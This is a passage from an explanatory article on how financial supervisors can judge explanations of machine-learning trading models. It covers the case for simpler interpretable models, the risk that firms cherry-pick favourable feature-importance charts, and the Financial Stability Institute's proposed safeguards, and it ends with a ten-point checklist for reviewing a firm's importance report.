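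The Rashomon set supports her case, because if many different models predict about equally well, some of them may be simple. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), including Rudin, argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this is more likely when outcomes are noisy, as price moves are. But the best model in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study of monthly returns, which are very noisy, was a neural network.

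In trading, the main difficulty with an interpretable model is keeping it small. A linear regression with 1,000 overlapping features has readable weights, but nobody can make sense of them together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. Some developers already limit complexity for this reason. The quantitative analysts interviewed for *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020) applied Ockham's razor, preferring simpler trading models to keep some human control over them.

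A supervisor can use Rudin's argument without banning complex models. The firm can build its best small model and report how much accuracy the complex one adds. If the small model explains 9.5% of the variation in price moves and the complex one 10%, the firm should have to say why the extra half a percentage point justifies the loss of clarity.

### When the firm chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer debugging a model wants to know how it works, but a firm explaining a disputed decision has a stake in which explanation is given. Because many explanations of the same decision are defensible and none is agreed to be correct, the firm can choose the one that suits it, and the recipient has little basis for challenging it.

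Five importance measures, four background periods and three ways of grouping features give 60 possible charts for one trading model. A firm could submit the most reassuring one without falsifying a number. Firms can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. The developers who produce the chart may want to deploy the model, while the risk function must decide whether to approve it. Fixing the method in advance and letting the validator pick the moments to explain each remove much of the freedom to choose. Access to the model helps most, because the validator can then change an input and see the result. A supervisor with that access depends much less on the firm's importance report.

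### The Financial Stability Institute's compromise

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. They list three limitations of explanation techniques besides inaccuracy and instability. An explanation may not hold for a wider population or another data set, there is no generally accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete, and a misleading explanation can look plausible.

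Despite these limitations, they would not ban models that firms cannot fully explain. They propose that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the required standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some by third parties), continuous monitoring, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should also be ready to withdraw it quickly if it finds a fault.

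The paper is mainly about banks and insurers. For trading models, better performance is a weaker reason for a supervisor to accept less explanation. The supervisor also benefits when a bank measures its risks more accurately, whereas a proprietary trader's more accurate price forecasts mainly increase the firm's own profit. Other traders may gain from tighter spreads.

The safeguards also work only if firms apply them. In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT.

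Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for complex models. This makes sense if the firm submits every result, but if it may choose which to submit, each additional method gives it another chance to find a favourable chart.

### A checklist for reading a report

1. Identify the model. The report should give its version and training period, and state whether the scores describe the deployed model or an average over retrained ones.
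2. Find the definition of importance. A chart labelled only "feature importance" should go back to the firm for the measure, the software settings, the test period and any background sample or reference input.
3. Ask when the firm chose the method. If it chose after an incident, request the results under at least one reasonable alternative.
4. Check the groups. All versions of imbalance belong together, including products such as trend times imbalance.
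5. Compare the scores with those of random or shuffled columns. A feature that scores no higher than these supports no claim about the strategy.
6. Ask how often the stated order changed when the firm retrained the model, and whether the firm resampled the data or changed only the random seed.
7. Look for a test that the ranking could have failed, such as a planted signal or the removal of the top group. Agreement between two similar methods does not count.
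8. Separate the forecast from the order. Read the thresholds, order sizes and limits alongside the scores, and ask whether any of them changed.
9. Choose several moments without consulting the firm, including one from a turbulent day, and ask for an exact replay of each. Then change one input and ask for the new orders.
10. Match each conclusion to its evidence. Importance scores can support the statement "the model relies mainly on order-book imbalance". "The algorithm resists spoofing" requires tests on altered order books, and "the algorithm is safe in a crash" requires stress tests and working limits.
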